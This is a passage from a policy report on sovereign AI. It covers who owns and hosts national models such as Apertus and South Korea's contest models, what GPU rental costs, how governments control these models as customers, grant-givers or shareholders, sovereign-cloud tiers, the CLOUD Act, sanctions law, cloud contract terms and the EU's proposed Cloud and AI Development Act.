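Control over a model affects only the people who use it. Switzerland can decide how Apertus treats a disputed referendum, but a Zurich resident who asks ChatGPT about it gets an answer that OpenAI has shaped. Even if the Swiss state owns everything from the supercomputer to the weights, it may have little influence on what most of its citizens read.

Low use also makes a model harder to improve, since developers learn from the questions users ask and the answers they reject. The Apertus team sees few of these. CSCS doesn't record prompts, and Public AI doesn't use or share them for training by default, which protects users but limits what the developers can learn. In September 2026 the team turned to Proton, a private Swiss company, which will share voluntary feedback from users of its AI assistant Lumo, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons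 KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Apertus's public developers trained it on a public machine, but they now depend on a private company for part of their knowledge of how people use AI.

The third problem is that Apertus offers some protection in an emergency, but only to organisations that can switch to it. Antoine Bosselut, another of the project's leads, told Swiss public television that the developers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut Switzerland off overnight. If that happened, an office that had never used Apertus would first have to find a host, connect its documents, test the answers and train its staff, while other offices competed for the same machines. Liip could move faster because it already runs both versions side by side. It had Apertus 1.5 working within a day of its release.

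Some uses of a public model don't require a large audience. Ticino's translation service may have few users, but the canton can decide how it works and keep it running, and no outside company sees the documents. EPFL's researchers have used Apertus as a base for medical models, work that depends more on access to the weights and the training record than on a popular chat website. Schlag says the project is not trying to compete with the leading companies' models. A government with the same aim can measure its control better by counting the public services that run on the model, or could switch to it within days, than by counting downloads.

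## Case studies of public money spent on private compute

Governments that don't own a machine like Alps have to pay someone who does. In 2024 few had done so for a national model. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) listed seven governments that were supporting such models, and five of the seven projects used supercomputers at public institutions. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates trained theirs on Amazon's cloud. South Korea and India have since begun spending public money on private machines on a much larger scale. South Korea's programme has the most public detail.

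### South Korea's contest

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to build a national foundation model. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). In August the ministry picked five teams, led by SK Telecom (a mobile operator), Naver Cloud (part of the Naver internet group), LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The ministry planned to cut the field in stages and support the last two teams until the end of 2027.

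The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports that the ministry favoured teams that would build their models from scratch and let other companies use them commercially. The ministry set aside 10 billion won (about $7 million) for data that all the teams would share and 20 billion for broadcast video, and gave each team another 2.8 billion for its own datasets. It also paid the overseas researchers whom Upstage recruited. The GPU support for 2025 was either 512 Nvidia B200s or 1,024 older H100s, depending on a team's plans.

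The companies develop the models under their own brands, and SK Telecom already uses its model in commercial services, which suggests that the companies own the rights rather than the ministry. Ownership matters less for a model whose weights are public, but the ministry has no obvious claim on a later version that a company keeps closed.

### Hosts that also compete

SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, two of the five competitors in Korea's national AI foundation model project, had also won a separate tender to supply the project's GPUs, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The government rented these GPUs and lent them to the other three teams. The two suppliers received no GPU support in 2025 but were to become eligible in the second half of 2026. SK Telecom planned to train on its own machines, according to its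 announcement, *SKT Consortium Selected for MSIT Project*.

SK Telecom's Haein cluster has more than 1,000 B200s in the company's Gasan data centre, according to RCR Wireless' *SK Telecom launches GPUaaS with Nvidia B200 cluster*. SK Telecom was competing in the national project, and it said in a February 2026 press release, *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy*, that the project was using Haein. The company also wrote the software that allots the cluster's chips and manages its jobs, so it ran the control plane for the contest.

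Whoever runs a control plane can usually see when a tenant's jobs start, how many chips they use and how often they crash. A rival developer could use this information to gauge the size of the tenant's next model and how well the training is going. A host may also be able to copy files that the tenant hasn't encrypted. No public evidence suggests that SK Telecom or Naver Cloud did any of this, and both sell cloud services to other companies, so they would lose customers in a scandal. Still, a public body that rents from one contestant on behalf of another needs more assurance than the host's reputation, such as an outside audit of the access logs.

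SK Telecom lacked the security certificate that the government normally expects of cloud suppliers, but it could bid because the ministry, for the first time, accepted an equivalent security plan instead. Certified competitors objected, according to RCR Wireless' *SK Telecom wins government AI bid in Korea*. An equivalent plan might be just as safe, but a certificate means that someone other than the bidder has checked the bidder's security.

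The arrangement is also legally odd because the ministry is SK Telecom's customer, while Upstage, which needs the chips, is the ministry's beneficiary. If SK Telecom cut Upstage off during a training run, the ministry would be the obvious party to complain, but its staff might be the last to learn of the problem.

It is less clear who hosts the teams now. In June 2026 the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group to install and run 10,000 more GPUs, at a cost to the state of about 2 trillion won, according to 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. Officials had first reviewed the bidders' documents and inspected their sites, as 최 (2026) reported in *[단독] 2조원 규모 정부 GPU 사업 우선협상대상자에 삼성SDS·네이버클라우드·엘리스그룹*. Two months later, the ministry's briefing on the contest gave the number and value of the teams' GPUs but did not name the operators. All the known hosts are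 Korean companies, so South Korea has both a territorial claim and a nationality claim over them.

### How the ministry eliminates teams

In January 2026 the ministry dropped the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI from the contest. Naver's model reused a component from Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model made by Alibaba, and the ministry ruled that it wasn't independent enough. This is a rare example of a government enforcing a condition on how a model is built. Motif Technologies, a start-up that had failed to get in the year before, then filled a vacant place.

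The next cut came on 18 August 2026. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, gives the scores:

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Average of the four teams | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert reviews | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User reviews | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

An index run by Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and tests by a Korean public agency accounted for the other 15. Members of the public decided 10 of the 25 user points. The ministry chose 200 people at random from about 1,400 volunteers, and 185 took part, but their scores did not change the outcome.

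Motif was eliminated even though its model scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than any other from outside the United States and China. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said Motif had done somewhat worse on usability and applicability. There had also been accusations of tuning models to the benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

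A different team came first in each part, and the ministry did not publish the teams' individual scores. Even a team that came last in all three parts could have trailed by at most 11.4 points out of 100, and the real margin was probably much smaller. Outsiders can't check whether the ministry set the cutoff in the right place. The ministry can audit the models reasonably well because it has them tested from the outside, which requires no help from a host. These tests reveal little about what happened on the host's machines.

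Elimination ends a company's support under the program, but the company can continue with its model and its dealings with the state. Naver Cloud lost its place in January and won part of the contract to run the state's new GPUs in June. In September it beat a consortium led by SK Telecom for a project to build a cybersecurity model. The government is lending it 256 B200s for that project for ten months, but the last five months depend on an interim evaluation, according to Money Today (2026). Motif joined a consortium bidding to run a free AI service for the public.

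The free service has the most precise conditions of any of these schemes. At least 50% of its models must be domestic ones that meet the contest's standard of independence, at least 30% must be domestic models from other companies, and no more than 20% may be foreign. In exchange, the ministry offered 512 B200s and promised money for running costs from 2027, as 서 (2026) reported in *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참*. The ministry planned to choose up to three operators and open the service by December 2026. Unlike a training grant alone, these quotas determine whose models citizens use, though they don't determine how those models answer.

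### What a GPU-hour costs

At the August briefing, officials valued the GPU support at about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion for the three remaining teams, based on six months' rent (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*). They said the support was about 1,000 B200s, up from around 768 in the first half of the year, but it was unclear whether this meant per team or in total. In October, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that the contest provides about 1,000 per company (서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*).

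Six months is about 4,380 hours, so the implied price of one GPU for one hour is

40,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 4,380) ≈ 9,100 won

or about $6.80 at the exchange rate of October 2026. If the three teams had been sharing 1,000 chips, the price would have been about $20, which is hard to believe for a B200.

The ministry's figure of 9,100 won per chip-hour is an official's estimate of the rental cost, and the invoiced amount may differ. Two other figures provide a rough check. In August 2025, SK Telecom's GPU costs were 100 million won a day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Interview] Taeyoon Kim, Head of Foundation Model at SK Telecom*. That is about 4,200 won per chip-hour if spread over 1,000 chips, less than half the ministry's figure, or about 8,100 won if spread over 512. The Swiss supercomputing centre's rate for Alps is 0.67 francs per chip-hour, a small fraction of the Korean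 price, but it is for an older chip and may not include the full cost of the machine.

Renting also leaves the state without any GPUs when the six months are over. The 10,000 GPUs of the June scheme cost about 200 million won each, the same as five half-year rentals of a B200 at the ministry's valuation. The comparison is loose because the purchase includes newer chips, but buying seems worth considering for a government with several years of steady work for its GPUs. The government would then control what happens to the machines when a contract ends, though not necessarily their daily operation. South Korea, for example, is paying companies to run the GPUs it buys.

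### The frontier project

By September 2026 the ministry had concluded that 1,000 GPUs per team were too few. It proposed a separate "frontier" project with 4.7 trillion won of public money, half of its 9.4-trillion-won AI budget request for 2027, according to *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (The Korea Herald, 2026). Of this, 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won would buy training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Companies would have to match the state's money with private investment. Ryu called matching the richest American firms unrealistic and hopes instead to come close to the best Chinese open models.

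That is 390 million won per GPU, or nearly $290,000, almost twice the average in the June scheme. The budget presumably covers servers, networking and other equipment as well as chips. On this breakdown, 83% of the public money for a sovereign model is spent on Nvidia hardware and related equipment.

The most important change for public control is that the state would buy shares instead of giving a grant. Bae told parliament that the ministry first considered giving the project to the contest's two winners, but switched to an open call and equity because giving 10,000 GPUs to one or two companies would have looked like favouritism. Ryu said equity lets the public share in the returns. The money is to come from a new fund that can give grants and subsidies, make loans or buy shares, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

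According to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026), Parliament passed the budget on 2 December 2026 with about 4.6 trillion won for the top-tier model, now described as covering GPUs, data infrastructure and support for talent. The ministry had planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed, choose the recipients as early as February 2027 and start in March. The older contest is continuing in parallel. Its current stage runs to the end of January, and the ministry expects to name the two finalists in mid-February.

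When officials described the frontier project in October, they had not decided whether to set up a special-purpose company, who would lead it, or whether foreigners could invest, as Ryu explained in 안's *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]* (2026). The state-owned Korea Development Bank will have to review the investment. A bank can judge whether a company is likely to survive and make money, but someone else will have to examine how its model behaves.

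The state's control will depend heavily on the size of its stake. If private investors put in as much as the state and receive the same kind of shares, the state will own half the company and nobody will be able to outvote it. But a lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, described the project in parliament as 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion of private money, which on the same terms would give the state 31%. Korean company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast to change a company's charter, so if every shareholder votes, blocking a change takes more than a third. With 31%, the state could pay for 10,000 GPUs and still lose a vote to change the company's purpose, unless it negotiates special rights in advance.

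Some experts doubt that both programmes can last. In Lee's *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argues that once a frontier model exists, companies and public bodies will use it instead of the contest's models. If that happens, the conditions the ministry attached to the contest will apply to models with few users.

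### Customer, grant-giver, shareholder

South Korea is taking on all three of these roles, and they come with quite different rights.

| | Customer of a host | Grant-giver to a developer | Shareholder in a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing the model | Chooses what to run, within the host's terms | Sets conditions before paying | Votes on directors and major changes |
| Auditing | Sees what the contract allows | Tests results and checks spending | Sees accounts, and more with a board seat |
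| Stopping the model | Can stop its own jobs | Can withhold the next instalment | Needs enough votes or allies |
| Keeping it running | Relies on the contract, or moves to another host | Has no direct claim on the host | Relies on the company's contract with its host |

A government that is only a customer has few rights, but it can use them quickly. A ministry that rents machines and holds its own weights can stop the model the same day and restart it elsewhere the following month, if it can find the chips. A ministry that buys answers from someone else's model has much less control. In November 2026 SK Telecom announced plans to sell public bodies API access to its own and other Korean models, according to *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합⋯"소버린 AI 토큰 공급"(종합)* (안, 박 and 권, 2026). The models would run in data centres that combine Nvidia's chips with those of the Korean firm Rebellions. A Korean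 agency that signed up would be buying a model whose development the state had supported, but without special terms in its contract it would have the same rights as any other customer.

South Korea's defence ministry signed a memorandum with SK Telecom and the science ministry in May 2026 to develop a military model based on SK Telecom's, with GPU support from the government, according to Digital Today. If the defence ministry ends up holding the military version's weights, it won't need SK Telecom to run the model.

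A grant-giver has the most influence before it hands out the money, which is when the Korean ministry could insist on training from scratch and reward promises of openness. Giving support in stages makes this influence last longer, since a team that hopes for another six months of GPUs has a reason to cooperate. After the last instalment, the state has only the control that the agreement and the model's licence give it. Lending GPUs instead of giving money stops a team from spending the grant on something else and lets the ministry take the GPUs back.

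A shareholder's influence can last as long as the company does, but it works slowly, through meetings and through directors who owe their duties to the company as a whole. Korean law lets anyone with 3% of the shares ask to see the accounting books, which would help the state find out what the company pays its host but not who has looked at users' prompts. Shares also give the state an interest in profit. A company with 11 trillion won of private capital will be under pressure to sell access to its best model, whereas entrants in the older contest got credit for releasing models openly. If state agencies are among the customers, the state will be both a part-owner of the seller and a buyer.

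A state could also buy a stake in the company that hosts the machines, which can turn them off. Switzerland holds a majority stake in one such host, Swisscom, but even a majority owner has to act through the board. South Korea's plan for a National AI Computing Center also gives the state shares in a special-purpose company, alongside private investors led by Samsung SDS. The government first set the public stake at 51% but later cut it to less than 30%, too little to win a vote without other shareholders' support.

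### India pays part of the bill

India's scheme keeps the state further from the machines, which private companies own and run. A start-up or university picks one of these companies, and the state pays up to 40% of the bill. In late 2024, Chavez described a plan for 10,000 GPUs at an estimated cost of $250–300 million, when the government was still inviting companies to join a list of approved suppliers. By late 2025, the government reported about 38,000 GPUs and an average price to users of 65 rupees (about 75 US cents) an hour.

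The Indian price is about a ninth of the Korean one, but the two are not really comparable, because the Indian price is what users pay after the subsidy, averaged over many kinds of chip. The Korean price is the full rental price of one of Nvidia's more expensive chips.

Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, is the best-known recipient. In April 2025 the government chose it to build a large language model from scratch and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months. Running continuously, these would supply about 18 million GPU-hours, three times what Apertus used, though Sarvam may have used fewer. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

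This kind of subsidy gives the state less control than the Korean arrangement does, because the developer deals with the host and the government only lowers the price. If the government stopped paying, Sarvam could carry on at full price. Having many suppliers on the list does offer some protection, because a developer whose host goes bankrupt or raises its prices can look for another, at least between training runs. But nearly all the suppliers depend on Nvidia, so the list doesn't protect against a shortage of Nvidia's chips or a change in American export rules.

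### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Chavez reports that Singapore launched SEA-LION in 2023 with a budget of about $52 million and trained the first versions from scratch on Nvidia A100s in Amazon's cloud. These models had 3 billion and 7 billion weights and were trained on 980 billion tokens. AI Singapore, the national programme behind SEA-LION, published the weights, so Amazon could not have taken the finished models away.

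After that, Singapore built on foreign open models. The second version started from Meta's Llama 3 and the third, in November 2024, from Google's Gemma 2. In late 2025 AI Singapore released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen. Amazon had leverage over the project only during the training run, but the choices Meta, Google or Alibaba made in training still affect the finished model, and any licence terms continue to apply.

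Yet the SEA-LION team has been able to change suppliers easily. It has used base models from three companies in two rival countries, and it keeps its data and expertise in Southeast Asian languages, which are the hardest part to replace. None of the three companies could have ended the project by refusing to release another model. If all three stopped publishing weights, the team could keep adapting old models, but it would fall further behind each year.

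In the Emirates, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models. It also trained on Amazon's cloud, and the newest model that Chavez lists needed only about 256 H100s. The institute builds its models from scratch and publishes their weights, and was still doing so in 2025 with the Falcon-H1 family. Abu Dhabi therefore has a say in every stage of training that Singapore leaves to others, though both rent Amazon's machines. Many of the Falcon releases come under the institute's own licence, which includes an acceptable-use policy through which a public body restricts what private users may do with the models.

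### An American grant with a supplier's money in it

In August 2025, Nvidia and the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, announced that they would jointly support fully open AI models for scientists. The foundation promised $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, partly as its own hardware and software. The Allen Institute for AI leads the work.

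Here the state gives a grant through the foundation, but it provides slightly less than half of the total funding. The other funder, Nvidia, makes the chips. Nvidia gains from any good open model that runs on its hardware, so its interests mostly match the foundation's. Their interests could conflict if the researchers wanted to move to a competitor's chips. The foundation could support the move with its own share of the money, but the researchers would then have to replace Nvidia's share.

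### What the contracts would add

The same questions give different answers for each programme, and in several places the public answer is incomplete.

| Programme | Who runs the machines | Who holds the weights | Main conditions | How the state can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean contest | SK Telecom and Naver Cloud in 2025; unclear for 2026 | The companies, and anyone who downloads released versions | Independent design, staged evaluation | Eliminate a team |
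| Korean frontier project | Undecided | Undecided | Matching private investment | Sell its shares or win a vote |
| Indian GPU scheme | Approved private companies | Developers such as Sarvam | Government approval of the project | End the subsidy |
| SEA-LION | Amazon, for the first versions | AI Singapore and anyone who downloads them | Licences of the foreign base models | Cut the budget |
| Falcon | Amazon | The Abu Dhabi institute and anyone who downloads them | Set by the institute itself | Cut the budget |
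| US open-model project | Allen Institute and its partners | Allen Institute, with open release planned | Open models for science | End the grant |

The table has no column for what the state may inspect at the host because governments and companies rarely publish their contracts. Announcements give the number of GPUs and the sum of money, but seldom the notice period, the right to see access logs, the rules for deleting copies of the weights, or what the host must do if a foreign government orders it to stop.

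Even members of parliament have trouble getting this information. When Park asked in October for records of how the Korean government chose the frontier project, Bae replied that the project was still at the idea stage and that some of the minutes hadn't been written up, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*. Later that month Bae said that the ministry had handed over everything on the official record, and that Park could read the draft budget request but not have a copy. A researcher is unlikely to obtain a hosting contract when a lawmaker has this much trouble getting the minutes of a 4.7-trillion-won decision.

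Few of these programmes have had a public dispute with a host. The disputes in South Korea have been about who got a contract and who lost a place, and the ministry made the decision in each. A dispute over a host's decision to suspend an account or refuse an audit would test different rights. The lack of such disputes might mean that the contracts are good, or that the hosts have had no reason to use their power while they are being paid. Cloud companies' commercial terms for governments are easier to read than these agreements, and they set out what a host promises when it does have a reason to use that power.

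## What sovereign-cloud products and contracts grant

The large cloud companies know governments worry about this power, and they sell "sovereign" clouds that they promise will limit it. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford HAI policy brief (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), reviews what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI offer governments under that label, and covers smaller firms more selectively.

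The study drew mainly on press releases, technical blogs and partner announcements, and included a product only if the company presented it as a matter of sovereignty. A data centre with Nvidia chips counted only if Nvidia or an official partner called it an "AI factory". Amazon's ordinary controls over where data are kept didn't count, because Amazon didn't market them in terms of sovereignty. This method is sensible for studying marketing but weaker for measuring control, since press releases rarely mention contract terms such as a vendor's right to suspend the service.

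The brief mainly finds that these products give countries more control over data, computing and local deployment, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" their dependence on the vendors. It discloses that Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS have all funded Stanford HAI and that one of the four authors is a consultant to Google, and it states that the authors worked independently. The funders probably would not have wanted this finding, but their interests are better served by the brief's advice that governments should accept some dependence on American providers and not treat sovereignty as an end goal.

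### Three tiers of sovereign cloud

The brief sorts the cloud products into three tiers by who operates them.

In a hyperscaler-operated cloud, the vendor owns and runs everything and adds software controls. Customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for example, can keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw them at any time, which makes the stored data unreadable to Microsoft. This works well for an archive but less well for an AI model, because the machine normally has to decrypt the weights and the user's question before it can answer, though confidential computing can shield them during processing. Holding the keys also doesn't ensure that the service keeps running.

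In a partner-operated cloud, a local company runs the hyperscaler's technology and decides who gets administrative access. France has two such clouds. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence group Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. Both sought SecNumCloud, France's strictest cloud-security qualification, which limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together.

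Meinhardt and colleagues describe this arrangement as a jurisdictional "shield" against American demands for data. It is a fairly good one, because Google's staff can't open the customer's files even if the company is ordered to hand them over. But Thales, Orange and Capgemini all do business in the United States, so an American court may have some power over them too. Google and Microsoft also still write the software, so a ban on supplying it would leave both clouds without security fixes.

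The brief puts the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in the same tier, although no partner operates it. Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, keeps it physically and logically separate from the rest of its cloud, and staffs it only with EU residents (soon only EU citizens). Amazon says these staff can get a copy of the source code in an emergency. These measures may make it hard for someone in Seattle to switch the cloud off remotely. But the subsidiaries are GmbHs, and German law lets the owner of a GmbH give its managing directors binding instructions, as long as the instructions are lawful. The brief rates the AWS cloud's legal protection as narrower than that of the French clouds.

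A disconnected cloud runs on the customer's premises or in another secure facility, with local staff and no link to the vendor's global network. Google, Microsoft and AWS sell versions of this, mostly for defence and critical infrastructure. Microsoft (2026) extended its version to large AI models, which customers run on their own hardware with Nvidia GPUs. Microsoft supports deployment, updates and "operational health". Microsoft's office software and basic cloud management also work without a connection to its cloud. Many of these installations are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how disconnected they are.

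| | Hyperscaler-operated | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Partner-operated (S3NS, Bleu) | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold the keys | Customer or vendor | Customer or Amazon's subsidiary | Customer or local operator | Customer |
| Who staffs the control plane | Vendor | Amazon's staff in the EU | Local operator | Customer or cleared local staff |
| Who supplies updates | Vendor | Amazon | Google or Microsoft, through the operator | Vendor, if the customer installs them |
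| Whose law reaches the operator | Host country's and vendor's home country's | Germany's, the EU's and, through the parent, America's | France's and the EU's, perhaps America's | Customer's own country's |
| What works if the vendor withdraws | Nothing on the service | Possibly everything, for a time | Existing service, without new updates | Existing service, until licences lapse or parts fail |

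The last row is mostly a judgement based on each product's design, since vendors don't publish tests in which they withdraw service from a government customer.

### How the CLOUD Act works

Sellers of sovereign clouds often mention the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to give American investigators emails stored in Ireland.

To get the contents of stored files, an American investigator needs a warrant from a judge, who must be persuaded that the files probably contain evidence of a crime. The investigator then serves the warrant on the cloud provider. The provider must be subject to American jurisdiction, which covers American companies and some foreign companies that do enough business in the United States. It must hand over any requested files in its "possession, custody, or control", even if they are stored abroad. A court can also forbid the provider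 to tell the customer.

The Act gives the provider 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change the demand. This applies if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and if handing over the data could break the law of a country that has a special agreement with the US government. Only a few countries, including Britain and Australia, have one. If the conflict is with any other country's law, the provider can still ask the judge to weigh that law, but the outcome is less certain.

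The Act doesn't require a provider to be able to decrypt its customers' data. If a ministry alone holds the keys, the provider may have only encrypted files to hand over.

The power to turn off a service comes from sanctions and export-control law, not from any of this. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and forbid American companies to deal with a named person, company or government body. The order doesn't need a judge's prior approval and can take effect at once, and wilfully breaking it is a crime.

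Disclosure exposes citizens' questions and perhaps the model's weights, whereas suspension makes the model unavailable. Encryption protects only against disclosure, so a government that buys a sovereign cloud for its encryption gets little protection against suspension.

The nationality of the company that runs the cloud also affects whether it must suspend a customer's service. Most American sanctions programmes bind American companies and their foreign branches, but not subsidiaries incorporated abroad. The programmes against Iran and Cuba bind those subsidiaries too. Under most programmes, then, Amazon's German subsidiaries might be able to keep serving a sanctioned customer, but the parent's American staff could not help them.

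### What a promise to go to court is worth

Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU data-protection law. Meinhardt and colleagues take these promises as an implicit admission that the added controls don't remove American jurisdiction. In June 2025, a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he added that this had never happened.

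Microsoft made its promise in April 2025 and committed to writing it into its contracts with European governments. That gives a government a claim for breach if Microsoft obeys an order without challenging it in court. Microsoft has the money for a long case and a strong commercial reason to win, since European governments would hesitate to buy from a supplier that had abandoned one of them. The threat of a lawsuit might also deter a White House that was not fully committed to the order.

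But a lawsuit does not by itself pause an order. Microsoft would need a judge to suspend the order before it took effect, and American judges tend to defer to the president on foreign policy and national security. If the judge refused, Microsoft would have to stop the service while the case continued. A win two years later would be of little use to a ministry whose benefits assistant had been offline in the meantime. The promise also covers only government orders, so it doesn't help if the vendor ends the contract for its own reasons.

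Microsoft's other commitment from April 2025 may be more useful. It said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if necessary. A partner that already runs the software, as Bleu does, could use the code fairly soon, but another company would first have to learn how to operate one of the largest software systems in the world.

### What the standard contracts allow

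A vendor's ordinary contract matters more often than sanctions law does. The table compares the 2025 versions of two such contracts that any customer can accept online. The audit terms come from each contract's data-protection addendum.

| | AWS Customer Agreement | Google Cloud Platform Terms of Service |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Immediately on notice, if AWS determines that the customer's use is a security risk, could expose AWS to liability or breaches the agreement | After 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable-use policy; immediately to protect Google's systems or obey the law |
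| Termination without cause | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Termination for legal reasons | Immediately, to comply with the law or a government's request | Immediately, if Google reasonably believes that continuing would break the law |
| Audit | Reports by outside auditors whom AWS selects | Similar reports, plus audits by customers that EU data-protection law covers, or by their auditors |
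| Retrieving data | For 30 days after termination, but not if AWS terminated for cause or for legal reasons | Customer must export before the contract ends |

In both contracts, the vendor first decides whether it has grounds to suspend an account, and the customer must dispute that decision without access to the account. Amazon's terms also allow termination at a government's "request", which may be much less than an order. A customer that wants to rely on Amazon's promise to contest orders should get that word changed.

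An AWS customer has a month to retrieve its data after an ordinary termination, but it has no such right after a termination for legal reasons, when a government would need it most. A ministry that keeps its only copy of the weights on Amazon's machines could therefore lose the model along with the service. AWS also caps its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which may be far less than the cost of rebuilding a national service.

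A national government can usually get better terms than these. It can ask the vendor to give up termination without cause, to suspend only the offending program instead of the whole account, and to warn a named official first. It can also ask for its own auditors to see the access logs, for notice of any foreign demand that the vendor may lawfully reveal, and for help moving off the service. The American federal government, a large buyer, has a standard disputes clause that requires contractors to keep working until a dispute over the contract is settled. A ministry elsewhere could ask for the same clause, which would be especially useful in a dispute over acceptable use.

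No ministry can negotiate away the vendor's duty to obey its own country's law.

EU customers have some exit rights whatever their contract says. Under the Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, a cloud customer can switch providers on at most two months' notice. The provider normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Charges for switching end in January 2027. For a large AI model, finding another host with enough free accelerators is harder than moving the files, and the Data Act doesn't guarantee that such a host will be available.

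### Europe's cloud sovereignty rules

The European Union has begun to define "sovereign" through a set of criteria. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a €180 million cloud tender that graded bidders on eight sovereignty objectives, including legal exposure, supply chain and control of operations. Bidders had to reach a minimum level on each objective before the Commission calculated a weighted score. These minimums avoid the flaw in Singh and Sengupta's index, where good encryption can make up for a foreign owner.

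On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would apply a similar idea to public bodies across the Union. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) justifies the proposal on the grounds that three non-EU hyperscalers hold over 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

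The proposal has four levels, and each includes the requirements of the levels below it. The requirements in this table come from Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The last column is an estimate because no authority has yet assessed a product.

| Level | Main requirements | Proof | What might qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
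| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited vulnerabilities to a foreign state | Provider's own declaration | Most hyperscalers' EU regions |
| 2 | All operating staff in the EU; safeguards against foreign access to data, foreign sanctions and interruption; source-code audits of foreign software | Independent audit | AWS European Sovereign Cloud |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, or control from an approved "associated" country | Independent audit | S3NS, Bleu |
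| 4 | EU ownership and control without exception; no foreign control over the software's development | Independent audit | A European firm with its own or independently maintained software |

To meet level 2, an American company would have to show that its European service wasn't exposed to American sanctions, which is difficult while the parent supplies the software. But the test is whether the company has taken adequate measures, and *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), written for the think tank Open Future, concludes that level 2 would still leave room for American sovereign clouds.

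An associated country must not have laws that can compel a cloud provider to disrupt its service or to enforce foreign sanctions that European law doesn't recognise. The United States has such laws, so it should not qualify under the current text. But the Commission would decide, and Irion points out that it could still approve a country after the law is adopted. The Commission would also settle disagreements between national authorities over a provider's level. Irion would give that job to an independent board, partly because the Commission is exposed to geopolitical pressure.

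Most public services may never reach these higher levels. Every provider to the public sector would have to meet level 1, with narrow exceptions, but a member state could require a higher level only for activities that help preserve "public order". Irion puts about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1. She also objects that the criteria leave out hardware, so a cloud could reach level 4 using only Nvidia chips. The draft limits how foreign companies may train AI models on data that the service generates, but doesn't clearly extend the limit to everything a customer stores there.

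The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google, objected from the other side, calling the proposal discriminatory on the day it appeared (Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). A senior Commission official had said before publication that the proposal aimed to make sovereignty measurable, not to exclude companies, and that it responded to growing concern about "kill switches" (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU cloud law faces strong lobbying despite momentum, senior official says*). The complaint fairly describes levels 3 and 4, which depend on nationality. But a foreign parent company's duty to obey its home government also depends on nationality, so a rule that ignored nationality would miss the risk it is meant to address.

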